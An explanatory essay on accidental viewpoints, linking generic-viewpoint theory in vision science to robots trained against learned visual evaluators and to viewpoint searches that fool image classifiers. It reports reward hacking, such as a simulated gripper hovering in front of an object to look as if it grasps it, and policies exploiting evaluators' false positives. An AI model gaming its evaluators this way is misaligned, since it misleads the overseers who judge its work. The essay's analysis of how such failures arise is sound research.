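# Accidental viewpoints and policies optimized against learned visual evaluators

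## What is an accidental viewpoint, and how can a robot come to use one?

An accidental viewpoint is a camera position, relative to a scene, from which things happen to line up so that the image suggests a structure that isn't there. The illusion disappears if the view changes slightly. Tourists use an accidental viewpoint when they pose for a photo so that a raised hand seems to prop up a distant tower. A robot can come to use one through training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

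The judges were people, and they saw only video. The technical paper behind the announcement, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, sets out the procedure. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or passes on the pair. A neural network called the reward predictor then fits those choices. It gives each moment of behavior a number, and the sums over the two clips, R(A) and R(B), yield the probability that a person prefers clip A:

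P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, a person should pick A about 73% of the time. A training algorithm adjusts the robot's behavior to raise the predicted total, while people keep comparing new clips. They judge less than 1% of what the robot does, and the predictor scores the rest.

In a short clip, a hand hovering in front of an object can look just like a hand closed around it, and a rater who confuses the two passes the mistake on to the predictor. The method allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. But random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while an illusion caused by the camera angle misleads every rater in the same way. Christiano's team found that gathering comparisons throughout training matters a great deal. In the video game Pong, a predictor fitted only to early comparisons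 sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless volleys. Fresh comparisons can correct that sort of error because people can see it, but they would probably not have helped with the hovering hand, since raters watching from the same camera would have misjudged it again.

OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth, and reported that this addressed the problem.

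On its own, the case shows only that training can lead a robot to use an accidental viewpoint and that people can be fooled by it. It does not show whether a network that takes images as input would also be fooled, or how often. The gripper deceived human evaluators, and OpenAI did not report what the gripper's reward predictor took as input. For the simulated robots in the technical paper, the predictor took numerical features from the simulator, not images. OpenAI also published only one example and did not report how many training runs ended this way or how well the lines worked. The technical paper never mentions the gripper, although later accounts often cite the paper as the source.

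### What a flat image leaves out

The trick works because of how cameras form images. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a chapter of a draft textbook from MIT, derives the rule from similar triangles. Put the camera at the origin and let a point in the scene lie X to the right, Y down and Z straight ahead. With a focal length f, the point lands in the image at

x′ = f·X/Z and y′ = f·Y/Z.

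Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number doesn't change where the point lands in the image, because the number cancels. Every point on a straight line through the camera therefore lands on the same spot. The image records a point's direction but not its distance, which is why the makers of *The Lord of the Rings* could film a near actor and a far one so that they looked like a wizard standing beside a hobbit.

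Suppose a camera has a focal length of 400 pixels, a cup is one meter away, and the gripper is 8 centimeters wide. At the cup's distance, the gripper spans 32 pixels. If it stops 20 centimeters short, on the line from the camera through the cup (the viewing axis), it spans 40 pixels and still overlaps the cup. If it instead misses by 20 centimeters to the side, it appears 80 pixels away from the cup, which is easy to see. Moving the camera 10 centimeters sideways would help reveal the first error, because the cup would shift by 40 pixels and the nearer gripper by 50, so they would separate by 10 pixels in the image.

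A single image still contains clues to depth. *Learning to Estimate Depth from a Single Image*, another MIT textbook chapter, lists shading, shadows, the shrinking of texture with distance, haze, the known size of familiar objects and the convergence of parallel lines. A viewer who knew the gripper's true width could in principle notice that 40 pixels is too many. But a sparsely drawn simulation may contain few of these clues. OpenAI's white lines presumably worked by adding a depth clue.

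### How a score shapes behavior

A policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its actions. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mapping from states to actions, and reinforcement learning as the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, the robot tries the task many times, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Many robotics projects give a single score to the whole attempt.

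To score an attempt, a simulator can check directly whether the fingers touch the cup, but on a real table somebody has to label each attempt by hand or write a formula that captures success. Both are laborious, which makes a learned evaluator that uses camera images appealing. A success detector is a learned model that predicts from images whether a task has been done. The broader category is the visual reward model, which turns images and an instruction into a score for training a policy. A success detector becomes a visual reward model when its output is used as the reward.

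A very simple early version, *VLM-RM* (2023) from the research organization FAR.AI, used CLIP, a network that converts pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The reward was the similarity between the current image and a sentence describing the goal, such as a humanoid robot kneeling. More recent models evaluate a sequence of frames. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Robometer, which takes eight frames of an attempt and returns a probability of success. Lee's team trained models to grade progress from 1 to 5. The team chose grades after comparing kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Progress scores trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true reward did, while learned yes-or-no verdicts did much worse.

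Every such evaluator makes mistakes. The relevant mistake here is the false positive, a failed attempt that the evaluator scores as a success. A false positive slightly lowers the evaluator's accuracy on a benchmark, but it does more damage in training because it makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn the score. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which false positives from one current reward model reinforced incorrect behavior in this way.

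The result is usually called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means behavior that earns the specified reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. They count the hovering gripper as another case, and they distinguish two sources of error in learned rewards. The human feedback may be wrong, or the model may generalize badly from correct feedback. Accidental viewpoints could lead to both kinds of error. People labeling flat video can mistake hovering for holding, and a network trained on correct labels may have had no examples of a gripper hovering along the viewing axis.

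An evaluator that receives only images must give the same score to any two attempts that produce the same images. If hovering and holding look identical in every frame, neither more training nor a better network will help, though a second camera might. How often this happens depends on the task. Touching or reaching a target is easy to fake from one angle. Lifting is harder to fake because the cup also has to rise in the image.

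### Accidental, unusual and adversarial images

The standard example of an accidental viewpoint is a wire cube seen head-on from far enough away that its front edges hide the ones behind and it looks like a flat square. *Exploiting the Generic Viewpoint Assumption* (Freeman, 1993) uses this example to introduce the assumption that an observer is not in a special position relative to the scene. Under this assumption, an observer who sees an image of a square should conclude that it shows a square, because a cube would look like that from almost no viewpoint. A generic viewpoint is the ordinary kind, where small changes of view leave the structure of the image the same. The assumption usually works well for vision, and it has a formal theory behind it. A person who sees a gripper neatly overlapping a cup and concludes that the two are touching is reasoning soundly, provided that nothing has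 arranged the overlap.

An accidental view is easy to confuse with an unusual one, which is merely rare in a model's training data. A recognizer that has seen thousands of upright chairs may fail on a chair lying on its back and photographed from floor level, but nothing in that picture lines up by coincidence, and the view stays just as odd if the camera moves a few centimeters. A view can also be accidental without being rare. Cameras that look straight down on a workbench are common in robotics, and from there a block held above a plate can look much like a block resting on it.

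An adversarial image contains a pattern, such as a printed sticker or faint noise spread over a photograph, that a person or an optimization procedure has designed to make a particular network err. The pattern does not require objects at different depths to line up, and it may mean nothing to a human viewer. An accidental viewpoint can mislead both people and networks because the image lacks information about the scene.

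More varied training images may fix failures on unusual views, and training against crafted patterns may make those patterns less effective, but neither recovers a distance that the camera never recorded. A recognizer's failure on a strange pose does not by itself show that the viewpoint was accidental, and neither does a policy's high score for a failed grasp. The simplest test is to look at the same moment from a slightly different position. If the apparent grasp turns out to be a gap, the viewpoint was accidental.

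### Who chooses the viewpoint?

A policy seldom moves the camera, which is typically fixed to a tripod or bracket, but it can still change the viewpoint by changing the scene. A viewpoint is a relation between camera and scene, so moving the gripper or pushing the object changes what lies in front of what. Freeman treats the orientation of an object and the position of the observer as interchangeable for this purpose, since a viewer assumes there is nothing special about either. The 2017 gripper only had to stop at the right place along the viewing axis.

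A robot with a camera on its wrist controls its viewpoint directly, because every arm movement also moves the camera. The gripper is mounted on the same wrist, so its body stays in the same part of every frame. An object appears between the open fingers whenever the arm points at it, whether it is one centimeter away or thirty, although it looks smaller from farther away.

Many current robots have both kinds of camera. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) reports experiments on an arm with one external camera and another on the wrist. Both are RealSense D435i units, which measure depth as well as color, but the experimenters discarded the depth readings before training. Although the images went to the policy and not a reward model, this choice shows how a system can end up relying on color images alone even when its cameras measure depth. The benchmark that Lee and colleagues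 built for visual reward models also includes both external views and views from cameras mounted on the robot.

None of this shows how common the problem is. *SOLE-R1*, a 2026 paper on a video-based reward model, states that policies trained on rewards from vision-language models quickly discover behaviors that look successful to the model but are not. That claim covers errors of perception and reasoning in general, most of which don't require alignment with a camera. To show that optimization favors accidental viewpoints in particular, researchers would have to find more of them after training than in the initial policy, and check success by some means other than the camera used for the reward.

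How much these coincidences matter depends on whether optimization produces them regularly or only occasionally. If a hovering gripper turns up once in a thousand training runs, it is a minor bug that a few white lines will fix. If training against a camera steadily pushes policies toward places where success and failure look the same in that camera's image, then the success rate measured through that camera becomes less trustworthy the longer training goes on.

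## Why does vision assume there is no coincidence, and how often is that wrong?

Infinitely many scenes could produce any flat image, yet people usually see just one, and usually the right one. They do this partly by assuming that their viewpoint is generic. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman made this assumption the basic rule of his theory of vision. As *The intersection of Hoffman's rule of generic views and Noë’s sensorimotor contingencies* (2025) explains, the rule admits only interpretations under which the image would stay stable if the viewpoint shifted a little.

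Vision assumes that nothing in view lines up by chance. How reliable that assumption is depends on how often things do line up by chance, and on whether anyone has arranged them to line up.

### Where the assumption came from

In the 1970s, Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn showed that from most viewpoints, a small step to the side doesn't change the structure of the image. Outlines stretch and shift, but the same edges still meet at the same junctions. From a few viewpoints, even the smallest step changes that structure, as when the back edge of a box comes out from behind the front one. Albert (1992), in *The Role of Genericity in the Perception of Illusory Contours*, describes a later version of the theory, in which the space around an object is divided into cells. Every viewpoint inside a cell gives an image with the same structure, and crossing the wall between two cells changes it.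 Accidental viewpoints lie on these walls, which have no thickness, so a viewpoint picked at random has zero probability of being accidental.

Thomas Binford used this kind of reasoning in 1981 to derive rules for interpreting line drawings. Albert gives two of them. If three or more curves cross at one point in an image, they cross at one point in space. If two or more curves end at the same point in an image, they end at the same point in space. The rules explain why a wire cube looks flat from certain directions. They also suggest why a gripper seems to touch a cup when its fingertips end at the cup's rim in the image.

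Andrew Witkin and Jay Tenenbaum argued in 1983 that such inferences are usually correct. An observer can treat a group of parallel curves as a unit, for example, because curves are hardly ever parallel unless a single process produced them all. David Lowe built a computer vision system on this idea in 1985. When two parallel lines were close together relative to the density of lines of that size in the image, the system inferred that they were opposite edges of one object. The psychologist Irving Biederman applied the idea to human vision, proposing that people identify an object's parts by properties that rarely arise by accident of viewpoint, such as straight or parallel edges. A part's ratio of length to width is less useful because it changes as the object turns.

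Nakayama and Shimojo (1992), in *Experiencing and perceiving visual surfaces*, extended the assumption to surfaces seen with two eyes and suggested that people learn it from experience. On their account, people see surfaces from random vantage points as they move around, and learn which images each arrangement of surfaces usually produces. The visual system then picks the arrangement most likely to produce the current image. Nakayama and Shimojo noted that this amounts to Bayesian inference that ignores how common each arrangement is.

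*Comparing Stories*, Jepson's commentary on their work, describes one of their displays, a cross that appears in depth when each eye receives a slightly different picture. The display could show either two separate, straight bars floating in space or a single cross with folded arms. The edges of the folded arms would look like unbroken straight lines only if the viewer were exactly level with them. That makes the view of the folded cross accidental, and people prefer to see the floating bars.

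### What observers report

Albert tested the assumption with illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the page is blank. In one display, black lines all stop along the border of an empty region, and most viewers see a white surface lying on top of them. Albert then added a second line at each end, so that two lines met at each of these points on the border. The ends were as well aligned as before, but the edge of a white surface covering the lines would now have to pass exactly through every meeting point, which could happen only from a special viewpoint.

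Twenty-five naive observers rated the strength of the contours and said whether the black lines seemed to continue underneath something. Twenty-one said they did in the original display, but only two did with the added lines. Albert repeated the comparison with semicircular arcs, adding arcs that met the first ones smoothly, and the count fell from 21 to zero. In both comparisons, observers also rated the contour as much weaker with the added lines or arcs.

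These differences are large, even for 25 people, but they have more than one possible explanation. The added lines also close shapes that were open before, and an older theory held that closure was the deciding factor. Albert replied that closure doesn't predict some of the depth relations people see and that, unlike the assumption of a generic view, it isn't justified by how real scenes produce images. He also noted that his results would follow equally well if observers assumed that separate objects are placed at random relative to one another. They would then be rejecting a coincidence between two objects rather than one between the objects and the eye.

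Albert described genericity, the assumption that there is no coincidence, as one of many factors that the visual system weighs, and other factors sometimes outweigh it. For example, people can see a cube in a special view of a wire cube, though naive observers rarely do.

### Putting a number on coincidence

Early researchers generally accepted an interpretation of an image if it needed no special viewpoint and rejected it if it did. *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Bayesian Framework* (Freeman, 1994) replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability. Freeman published a shorter account, *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, in *Nature* in 1993.

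The derivation starts with three quantities. S is the scene, or whatever the observer wants to know about it, such as an object's shape. The letter v stands for what Freeman calls generic variables, which the observer doesn't need to know precisely, such as the position of the camera or the direction of the light. The observed image, y, is a list of pixel values. A rendering function f(v, S), the sort of calculation used in computer graphics, gives the ideal image of scene S under conditions v. Freeman assumes that the observed image equals the ideal one plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so that

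P(y | S, v) ∝ exp(−‖y − f(v, S)‖² / 2σ²)

The expression between the double bars is the difference between the two images, and squaring it means squaring the difference at each pixel and adding up the results. The closer the ideal image is to the observed one, the higher the probability. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a scene and a viewpoint together:

P(S, v | y) = P(y | S, v) · P(S) · P(v) / P(y)

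P(S) and P(v) are the probabilities of the scene and the viewpoint before anyone sees the image. Multiplying them is valid only if the scene and viewpoint are independent, which Freeman assumes.

Since the observer doesn't care about v, the next step is to add up the probabilities over all its values:

P(S | y) = [P(S) / P(y)] · ∫ P(y | S, v) · P(v) dv

If all viewpoints are equally likely, the integral measures what share of them would have produced an image like y. When the noise is small, only viewpoints close to the best-fitting one, v₀, contribute much. Freeman therefore approximates f near v₀ with a Taylor series, which uses the first and second derivatives of the image. The function inside the integral becomes a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a standard formula. The result is

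P(S | y) = k · exp(−‖y − f(v₀, S)‖² / 2σ²) · P(S) · 1/√det(C)

The constant k is the same for every scene. The exponential is the image fidelity, which is high if the scene accounts well for the picture. P(S) is the prior, and 1/√det(C) is the generic view term. C is a matrix with the entries

Cᵢⱼ = f′ᵢ · f′ⱼ − (y − f(v₀, S)) · f″ᵢⱼ

where f′ᵢ is the rate at which the image changes with the i-th generic variable and f″ᵢⱼ is a second derivative. If the scene reproduces the image perfectly, the second part of each entry disappears. With only one generic variable, √det(C) is then simply the speed at which the image changes, ‖f′‖. The image stays within the noise over a range of about σ/‖f′‖, so if it changes twice as fast, the range is half as wide and the scene is half as probable.

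One sentence in the 1994 chapter mistakenly says that the generic view term becomes large when the image changes quickly. In the equation, the term shrinks, and the *Nature* paper correctly says that high derivatives lower a scene's probability.

### A bump or a tube?

Freeman's main example is a shaded picture that people see either as a bump lit from the left or as a dimple lit from the right. He computed five surfaces that would each reproduce it exactly under suitable lighting. Two are the bump and the dimple. The other three look like tubes, and their ridges have to line up with the light. Moving the light slightly changes the picture of a tube a good deal but hardly affects the picture of the bump.

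All five candidates fit the image equally well, and Freeman gave them equal priors, so only the generic view term could separate them. The bump and the dimple each scored 1.0 on a relative scale, and the tubes scored 0.30, 0.23 and 0.30. The scores favor the bump and the dimple, which agrees with what people see, but the preference is mild. If these five were the only candidates, there would still be a 29% chance that the surface was one of the tubes.

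Freeman thought the noise model might be the cause. People easily notice the long streaks that appear in a tube's picture when the light moves, but the model measures only the total squared difference between pixels. He tried another model, which depends on the single pixel that changes most, and the tubes scored even higher, at 0.70, 0.43 and 0.70. Both models favor the bump and the dimple, but how strongly depends heavily on how one measures image similarity.

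In another example, the generic view term changes which of two surfaces is judged more probable. Freeman took a picture of a plausible surface, added noise, and used a standard algorithm to find a second surface that would reproduce the noisy picture when lit at a grazing angle. The second surface fits better, with a fidelity of 0.98 compared with 0.61 for the plausible one. It is also smoother, which a typical prior would favor. But it produces the picture only if the light and the object are in exactly the right positions, so its generic view term is only 0.02, compared with 4.1 for the plausible surface. Without any prior for smoothness, the plausible surface is more than 100 times as probable. Freeman constructed this example to make his point, so it doesn't show how often real images need the generic view term.

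The term can favor different kinds of object depending on the picture. Freeman compared a dull surface with a shiny one that would produce the same picture. For one picture, the dull interpretation was more stable, because highlights move quickly when a shiny object turns. For another, the shiny interpretation was more stable, because the dull surface had to be so tall that its parts shifted noticeably as it turned.

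### A square or a wire cube?

The wire cube that looks like a square is a more concrete example, but Freeman's formula doesn't apply to it directly. When a flat square faces the camera, a slight tilt at first barely changes its outline, so the first derivatives are zero and the formula divides by zero. Freeman acknowledged that his approximation breaks down in such cases and offered a variant that avoids the problem, but we can also just count the views.

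Suppose an observer views a cube in orthographic projection, where distance doesn't affect apparent size. Each side is 200 pixels long, and the observer can't detect differences smaller than one pixel. If the cube turns by a small angle θ (in radians) from the head-on position, its back face slides out from behind the front face by 200 · sin θ, or about 200θ pixels. The shift reaches one pixel when θ = 1/200 = 0.005, which is less than a third of a degree.

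The cube has six faces, so it can pass for a square from six directions. The viewpoints within an angle θ of one direction form a round cap on the sphere of all possible directions, and a small cap covers about θ²/4 of the sphere. Six caps cover

6 × 0.005² / 4 = 0.0000375

or about 1 view in 27,000.

A flat square has no back face, and tilting it only makes one dimension look shorter. The apparent length is 200 · cos θ, or about 200 − 100θ² pixels. It takes a tilt of 0.1 radians, nearly six degrees, to lose one pixel. The square can face the camera from the front or the back, so the share of suitable views is

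2 × 0.1² / 4 = 0.005

or 1 in 200.

Most views of a flat square don't look square either, but a random view of one is about 133 times as likely to look square as a random view of a cube (0.005 / 0.0000375). In general, this ratio is two thirds of the side length divided by the tolerance. For an object 20 pixels across, it falls to about 13, so a blurry or distant camera gives much weaker evidence against a coincidence.

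The odds that the object is a square depend on both the ratio and how common wire squares and cubes are. In a workshop with 133 wire cubes for every wire square, an image of a square would be equally likely to come from either.

### How common are accidental views?

Kender and Freudenstein (1987) pointed out in *What Is a 'Degenerate' View?* that accidental views can happen by chance because resolution is limited. A real camera can't tell a perfect alignment from one that is off by a fraction of a pixel, so each wall between Koenderink's cells becomes a region with some area. With unlimited resolution, the walls would have no thickness and the chance of an accidental view would be zero. For the cube, a tolerance of one pixel raises it to 1 in 27,000.

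They also argued that a view of an object with flat faces is degenerate (their word for accidental) only with respect to a particular rule for interpreting images. Suppose the top of a pole meets a distant roofline in a photograph. The view is degenerate for an observer who infers that lines meeting in the image also meet in space, but it doesn't mislead someone who is only counting poles.

Later estimates of the frequency are much higher than the cube example suggests. In *A computational model of view degeneracy*, Dickinson, Wilkes and Tsotsos (1999) estimated that degenerate views typically occur with a probability of 20%, and up to 50% under some settings. These figures are for random views of a flat-faced object through a perspective camera, with settings typical of an object recognition system.

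Twenty percent is over 5,000 times the cube's 1 in 27,000, mainly because it takes much less for some coincidence to occur than for a whole cube to pass for a square. The cube passes for a square only when the camera is in the right position both horizontally and vertically, but a single face shrinks to a line whenever the camera is close to the plane of that face. These viewpoints form a band all the way around the sphere of possible views. With a tolerance of one pixel, each band covers 0.5% of the sphere. The cube's three pairs of parallel faces give three bands, which together cover about 1.5% of all views, already 400 times as many as the views in which the cube passes for a square.

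A coarser tolerance raises the figure further. If the cube is only 40 pixels across and the edge-finding software can be off by two pixels, the three bands cover nearly 15% of views. A more complicated object has more edges and corners that can line up. A figure like 20% is therefore plausible even when nobody is trying to create a coincidence, though this arithmetic doesn't reproduce the model of Dickinson and colleagues.

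Vision fails less than 20% of the time because many of these coincidences only merge two corners or hide one edge, and the rest of the image still identifies the object. But they cause enough trouble that *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined how current neural networks react to them.

The share of views that would make a hovering gripper appear to be holding a cup is between these extremes. Suppose the gripper has stopped 20 centimeters from the cup and seems to hold it whenever their centers appear less than 4 centimeters apart. For a distant camera in a random position, this happens if the camera is within about 0.2 radians of the line through both objects, on the gripper's side, which is true of about 1 view in 100.

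### Why one camera can't tell

*A Quantitative Analysis of View Degeneracy* (Wilkes, Dickinson and Tsotsos, 1995) showed that a system can't detect a degenerate view from a single camera position. Two corners that line up can look exactly like two corners that touch. A system that has to recognize objects from one arbitrary viewpoint must therefore either tolerate undetected coincidences or use camera settings that make them acceptably rare.

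Wilkes and his coauthors proposed adjusting the focal length. Zooming in spreads the object over more pixels, so a near miss shows up as a gap, but it also narrows the field of view. In the cube example, doubling the number of pixels along each side halves the width of the bands. Zooming doesn't help if the alignment is exact. It enlarges the picture without changing which points lie behind which, so a gripper on the viewing axis stays there at every focal length.

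### What the scene was likely to be

The inference can fail even when accidental views are extremely rare. Richards and Jepson (1992), in *What Makes a Good Feature?*, imagine a world in which sticks lie at random in space. An observer sees two sticks whose ends appear to meet in a V. By Binford's rule, the observer should infer that the ends also meet in space.

Let ε be the distance within which two ends count as meeting, as a fraction of the size of the space. Ends that meet in space always appear to meet in the image. Ends that don't will appear to meet with a probability proportional to ε², the area of a small disc. Seeing the ends meet in the image therefore multiplies the odds of a real V by about 1/ε². But if ends lie at random, the probability that they really meet is proportional to ε³, the volume of a small ball. Multiplying these prior odds by 1/ε² gives odds proportional to ε.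 If ε is 0.01, and leaving out the constants, the image multiplies the odds of a real V by 10,000, but the prior odds are one in a million. The chance that the V is real is then about 1 in 100. Richards and Jepson write that in such a world the natural conclusion is "almost always guaranteed to be WRONG."

Binford's rule works in everyday life because real objects aren't scattered like this. Branches grow out of trunks, and carpenters join table legs to tabletops. If 1 in 100 pairs of sticks really met, the same evidence would favor a real V by about 100 to 1. Jepson, Richards and Knill argue more generally in *Modal Structure and Reliable Inference* that regularities in the world make the evidence of the senses reliable.

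The same goes for the gripper. People can reasonably take overlap for contact because hands that reach for cups usually grasp them. A robot at the start of training may be less reliable. Suppose it grasps the cup in 1% of its attempts and otherwise stops 20 centimeters away in a random direction. About 1% of those failures would look like grasps, so roughly half of all apparent grasps would be false, even though accidental views would be rare and nothing would have made them more likely.

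In his commentary, Jepson also objects to relying on generic views alone, because people sometimes prefer an interpretation that requires an accidental viewpoint. He describes a drawing of toy blocks in which several edges line up. An interpretation without any accident of viewpoint would require blocks floating in special alignments and at least one distorted cylinder. People instead see ordinary blocks from an accidental viewpoint. Jepson argues that floating blocks would be so unlikely to line up that an accidental viewpoint is the better guess.

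It is also unclear which coincidences should count. The floating bars in Nakayama and Shimojo's display are supposed to have a generic view, but the center of one bar appears exactly in front of the other's, and almost any movement would separate the centers. If centers count, both interpretations are accidental, and the rule can't choose between them. One could ignore centers, but Jepson found that arbitrary without a theory to justify it.

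Finally, people prefer some interpretations to others even when none requires an accidental viewpoint. Jepson altered the cross so that the edges of its horizontal bar were no longer parallel or in line with each other. Many folded shapes would then fit the image from generic viewpoints, yet observers reported at most three distinct interpretations. Jepson suggested that they expected surfaces to often be flat, connected or rectangular.

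Nakayama and Shimojo had left out expectations about how common different scenes are because they doubted that the visual system could learn accurate frequencies for every kind of scene. Jepson agreed, but replied that an observer needs only the rough knowledge that certain arrangements, such as right angles and aligned parts, are far more common than chance would make them. This fits Freeman's formula, which has a separate factor for the prior. Freeman valued the generic view term partly because it reduces the reliance on priors, but that term can't replace them.

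### When the view depends on the scene

For a fixed camera, knowing the viewpoint can remove much of the evidence against a coincidence. Jepson considered an observer who can tell from the display that the view is close to head-on, so only viewpoints in that narrow range matter. If the folded cross and the floating bars look alike from a good share of those viewpoints, the image gives no reason to prefer either, and the observer has to rely on prior expectations.

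A more serious problem arises when the viewpoint and the scene aren't independent. Nakayama and Shimojo's moving observer sees things from random positions, so misleading angles arise only by chance. The Ames room is designed to break this condition. Its walls, floor and ceiling slant so that they look like an ordinary rectangular room through one peephole. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* (2013) notes that most people fail to see the distortion, although human vision copes very well with cups, tables and other everyday objects.

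Visitors who see an ordinary room are reasoning correctly by Freeman's formula. The prior favors an ordinary room because slanted rooms are rare, and the generic view term favors it because a small eye movement would reveal a slanted room's distortion. The visitors are wrong because the builder designed the room to look ordinary from the peephole, which keeps the eye in place.

To allow for this, the derivation would have to replace P(v), the probability of a viewpoint, with P(v | S), the probability of that viewpoint given the scene, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose somebody shows wire cubes only from head-on. Every cube then looks like a square, whereas a flat square at a random angle looks square in 1 view out of 200. The image that used to favor the square by 133 to 1 now favors the cube by 200 to 1. Even if the person deliberately turned just 1 cube in 200 to face the camera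 and left the rest at random angles, the evidence for the square would disappear.

Jepson considered cases where a demonstrator chooses the view. A demonstrator who wants to communicate clearly will pick a view that shows the object as it is, which makes the obvious interpretation safer. A demonstrator might instead want to present an ambiguous view, but Jepson doubted that observers should expect "a context as convoluted as that." His doubt is reasonable for most of what people look at. The estimate that a hovering gripper looks like a grasp in 1 view out of 100 similarly assumes that the gripper stops without regard to where the camera is. Training a policy on rewards from that camera can make this assumption false, even if nobody intends to deceive.

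## What do searches over poses and viewpoints find in trained image recognizers?

Unlike Freeman's formula, a neural network trained to recognize objects has no built-in term that lowers the probability of scenes that need a special viewpoint. Training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the correct label on most of its training photographs, so its response to an unusual view depends largely on which views those photographs contain.

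People choose where to stand when they take a picture, so the training photographs don't show objects from random directions. If they did, accidental views would be rare among them, and training could produce much the same preference as Freeman's formula. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Strike (with) a Pose* that photo collections reflect photographers' aesthetic tendencies. Newer collections have a similar bias. According to *Ultimate3D* (2026), most images in the instruction datasets for multimodal language models show their subjects from the front or from common side or overhead positions.

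ObjectNet, a 2019 test set that varies backgrounds, camera viewpoints and object rotations, gave early evidence that viewpoint matters. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It labeled 86% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 36% of the ObjectNet photographs in categories it had learned. ObjectNet changes several things at once, so the gap can't be attributed to viewpoint alone. A fixed set of photographs also can't show how badly a network does from its worst viewpoint, so researchers began to search for such viewpoints directly.

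A small change of view again tests whether a viewpoint is accidental. If the network is still wrong after the camera moves ten degrees in any direction, a precise alignment can't be the cause of the error.

### Strange poses

Alcorn's team rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background. The team mainly tested Google's Inception-v3, which had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The network was right 83% of the time across 36 ordinary views of each object. The team then rotated the objects at random and placed them anywhere in the camera's field of view. For the median object, the network was right in only 3% of these poses.

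Many of the poses were extreme. Some buses were upside down, and others were too close to the camera or far away. Correct answers clustered at short distances, so the object's small size in the image probably caused some of the errors.

Accidental viewpoints are too rare to account for a failure rate of 97%, even by the high estimates of Dickinson and colleagues. Alcorn's team also found that confident errors were spread almost evenly over every angle and position, whereas accidental views should cluster where edges or faces line up. The network did far better on ball-like objects, which look nearly the same from every side and so have few unusual views.

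A second experiment started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees of rotation or a sideways shift of 2 pixels. Shifting a lone object by 2 pixels hardly alters its picture, so the error must come from the network. This sensitivity differs from the rapid change that Freeman's formula penalizes, because his derivative measures change in the image rather than in the network's answer.

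The errors also carried over to other networks. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, but it also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so the labels it gave are more informative than its error rate. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 28%. Both figures are far above chance with 1,000 possible labels, but agreement would probably be higher if the pictures clearly looked like a particular wrong object.

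### Searching for broad failures

Alcorn's method needed a 3D model of each object, but in *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched viewpoints around real objects. They took 100 photographs of an object from different positions and used them to train a neural radiance field, a network that stores the color and density at each point in space and can render the object from new positions. They then searched over six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position.

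Instead of looking for one bad viewpoint, ViewFool looks for a whole distribution of them, p, that maximizes

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

Here v is a viewpoint drawn from the distribution p, R(v) is the rendered image, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over viewpoints. H(p) is the entropy of p, which grows as p spreads out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. In each of 100 rounds, the method renders 50 viewpoints and shifts p toward those that fool the classifier most.

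Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single viewpoint. Dong's team wanted to avoid this partly because nobody can place a real camera at an exact viewpoint. They also worried that the search would exploit small rendering flaws, which were unlikely to mislead the classifier over a range of views. The entropy term also works against accidental viewpoints, because a view that fools the classifier only within a third of a degree, like the view that makes a cube look like a square, adds little to an average over a broad range.

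The term itself has only a mild effect at the team's setting of λ = 0.01. Narrowing the distribution 75-fold in two directions would lower the term by 0.01 × 2 × ln 75, or about 0.09, which a moderately higher loss could easily offset. Sampling is probably the bigger obstacle. When 50 viewpoints are scattered over several degrees, few or none will land on a very narrow target, so the search gets little indication that the target exists.

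The results fit this explanation. On 100 synthetic objects, random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time. Without the entropy term, 92% of the viewpoints drawn from the final distribution fooled it, even though they varied by a standard deviation of 4.6, 1.7 and 2.5 degrees in the three camera angles. With the term, the success rate fell to 89% and the standard deviations rose to 21.6, 3.4 and 7.5 degrees. The search found large regions of failure with or without the term.

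Dong's team also came close to testing for an accidental viewpoint. For each of eight real objects, they found the worst viewpoint by computer, filmed a video around it and tested 100 frames. The classifier was wrong in at least 81% of frames for seven of the objects, calling a school bus a harmonica and a pineapple a plate. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange. The errors persisted as the camera moved, so they weren't accidental in Freeman's sense. The team had also limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognizable to people, whereas an accidental view should mislead people too.

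Ruan's team, which overlaps with Dong's, extended the method into GMVFool. It replaces the single cloud of viewpoints with a mixture of several, so one run can cover separate regions of failure, and it cuts the time per object from eight hours to three minutes. With five clouds, it fooled ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did (just under 92%), while the entropy rose from −10.1 to −0.7. Splitting one cloud into five of the same size can add at most ln 5, or 1.6, to the entropy. If the estimates are right, most of the increase must come from wider clouds, which again suggests broad failures.

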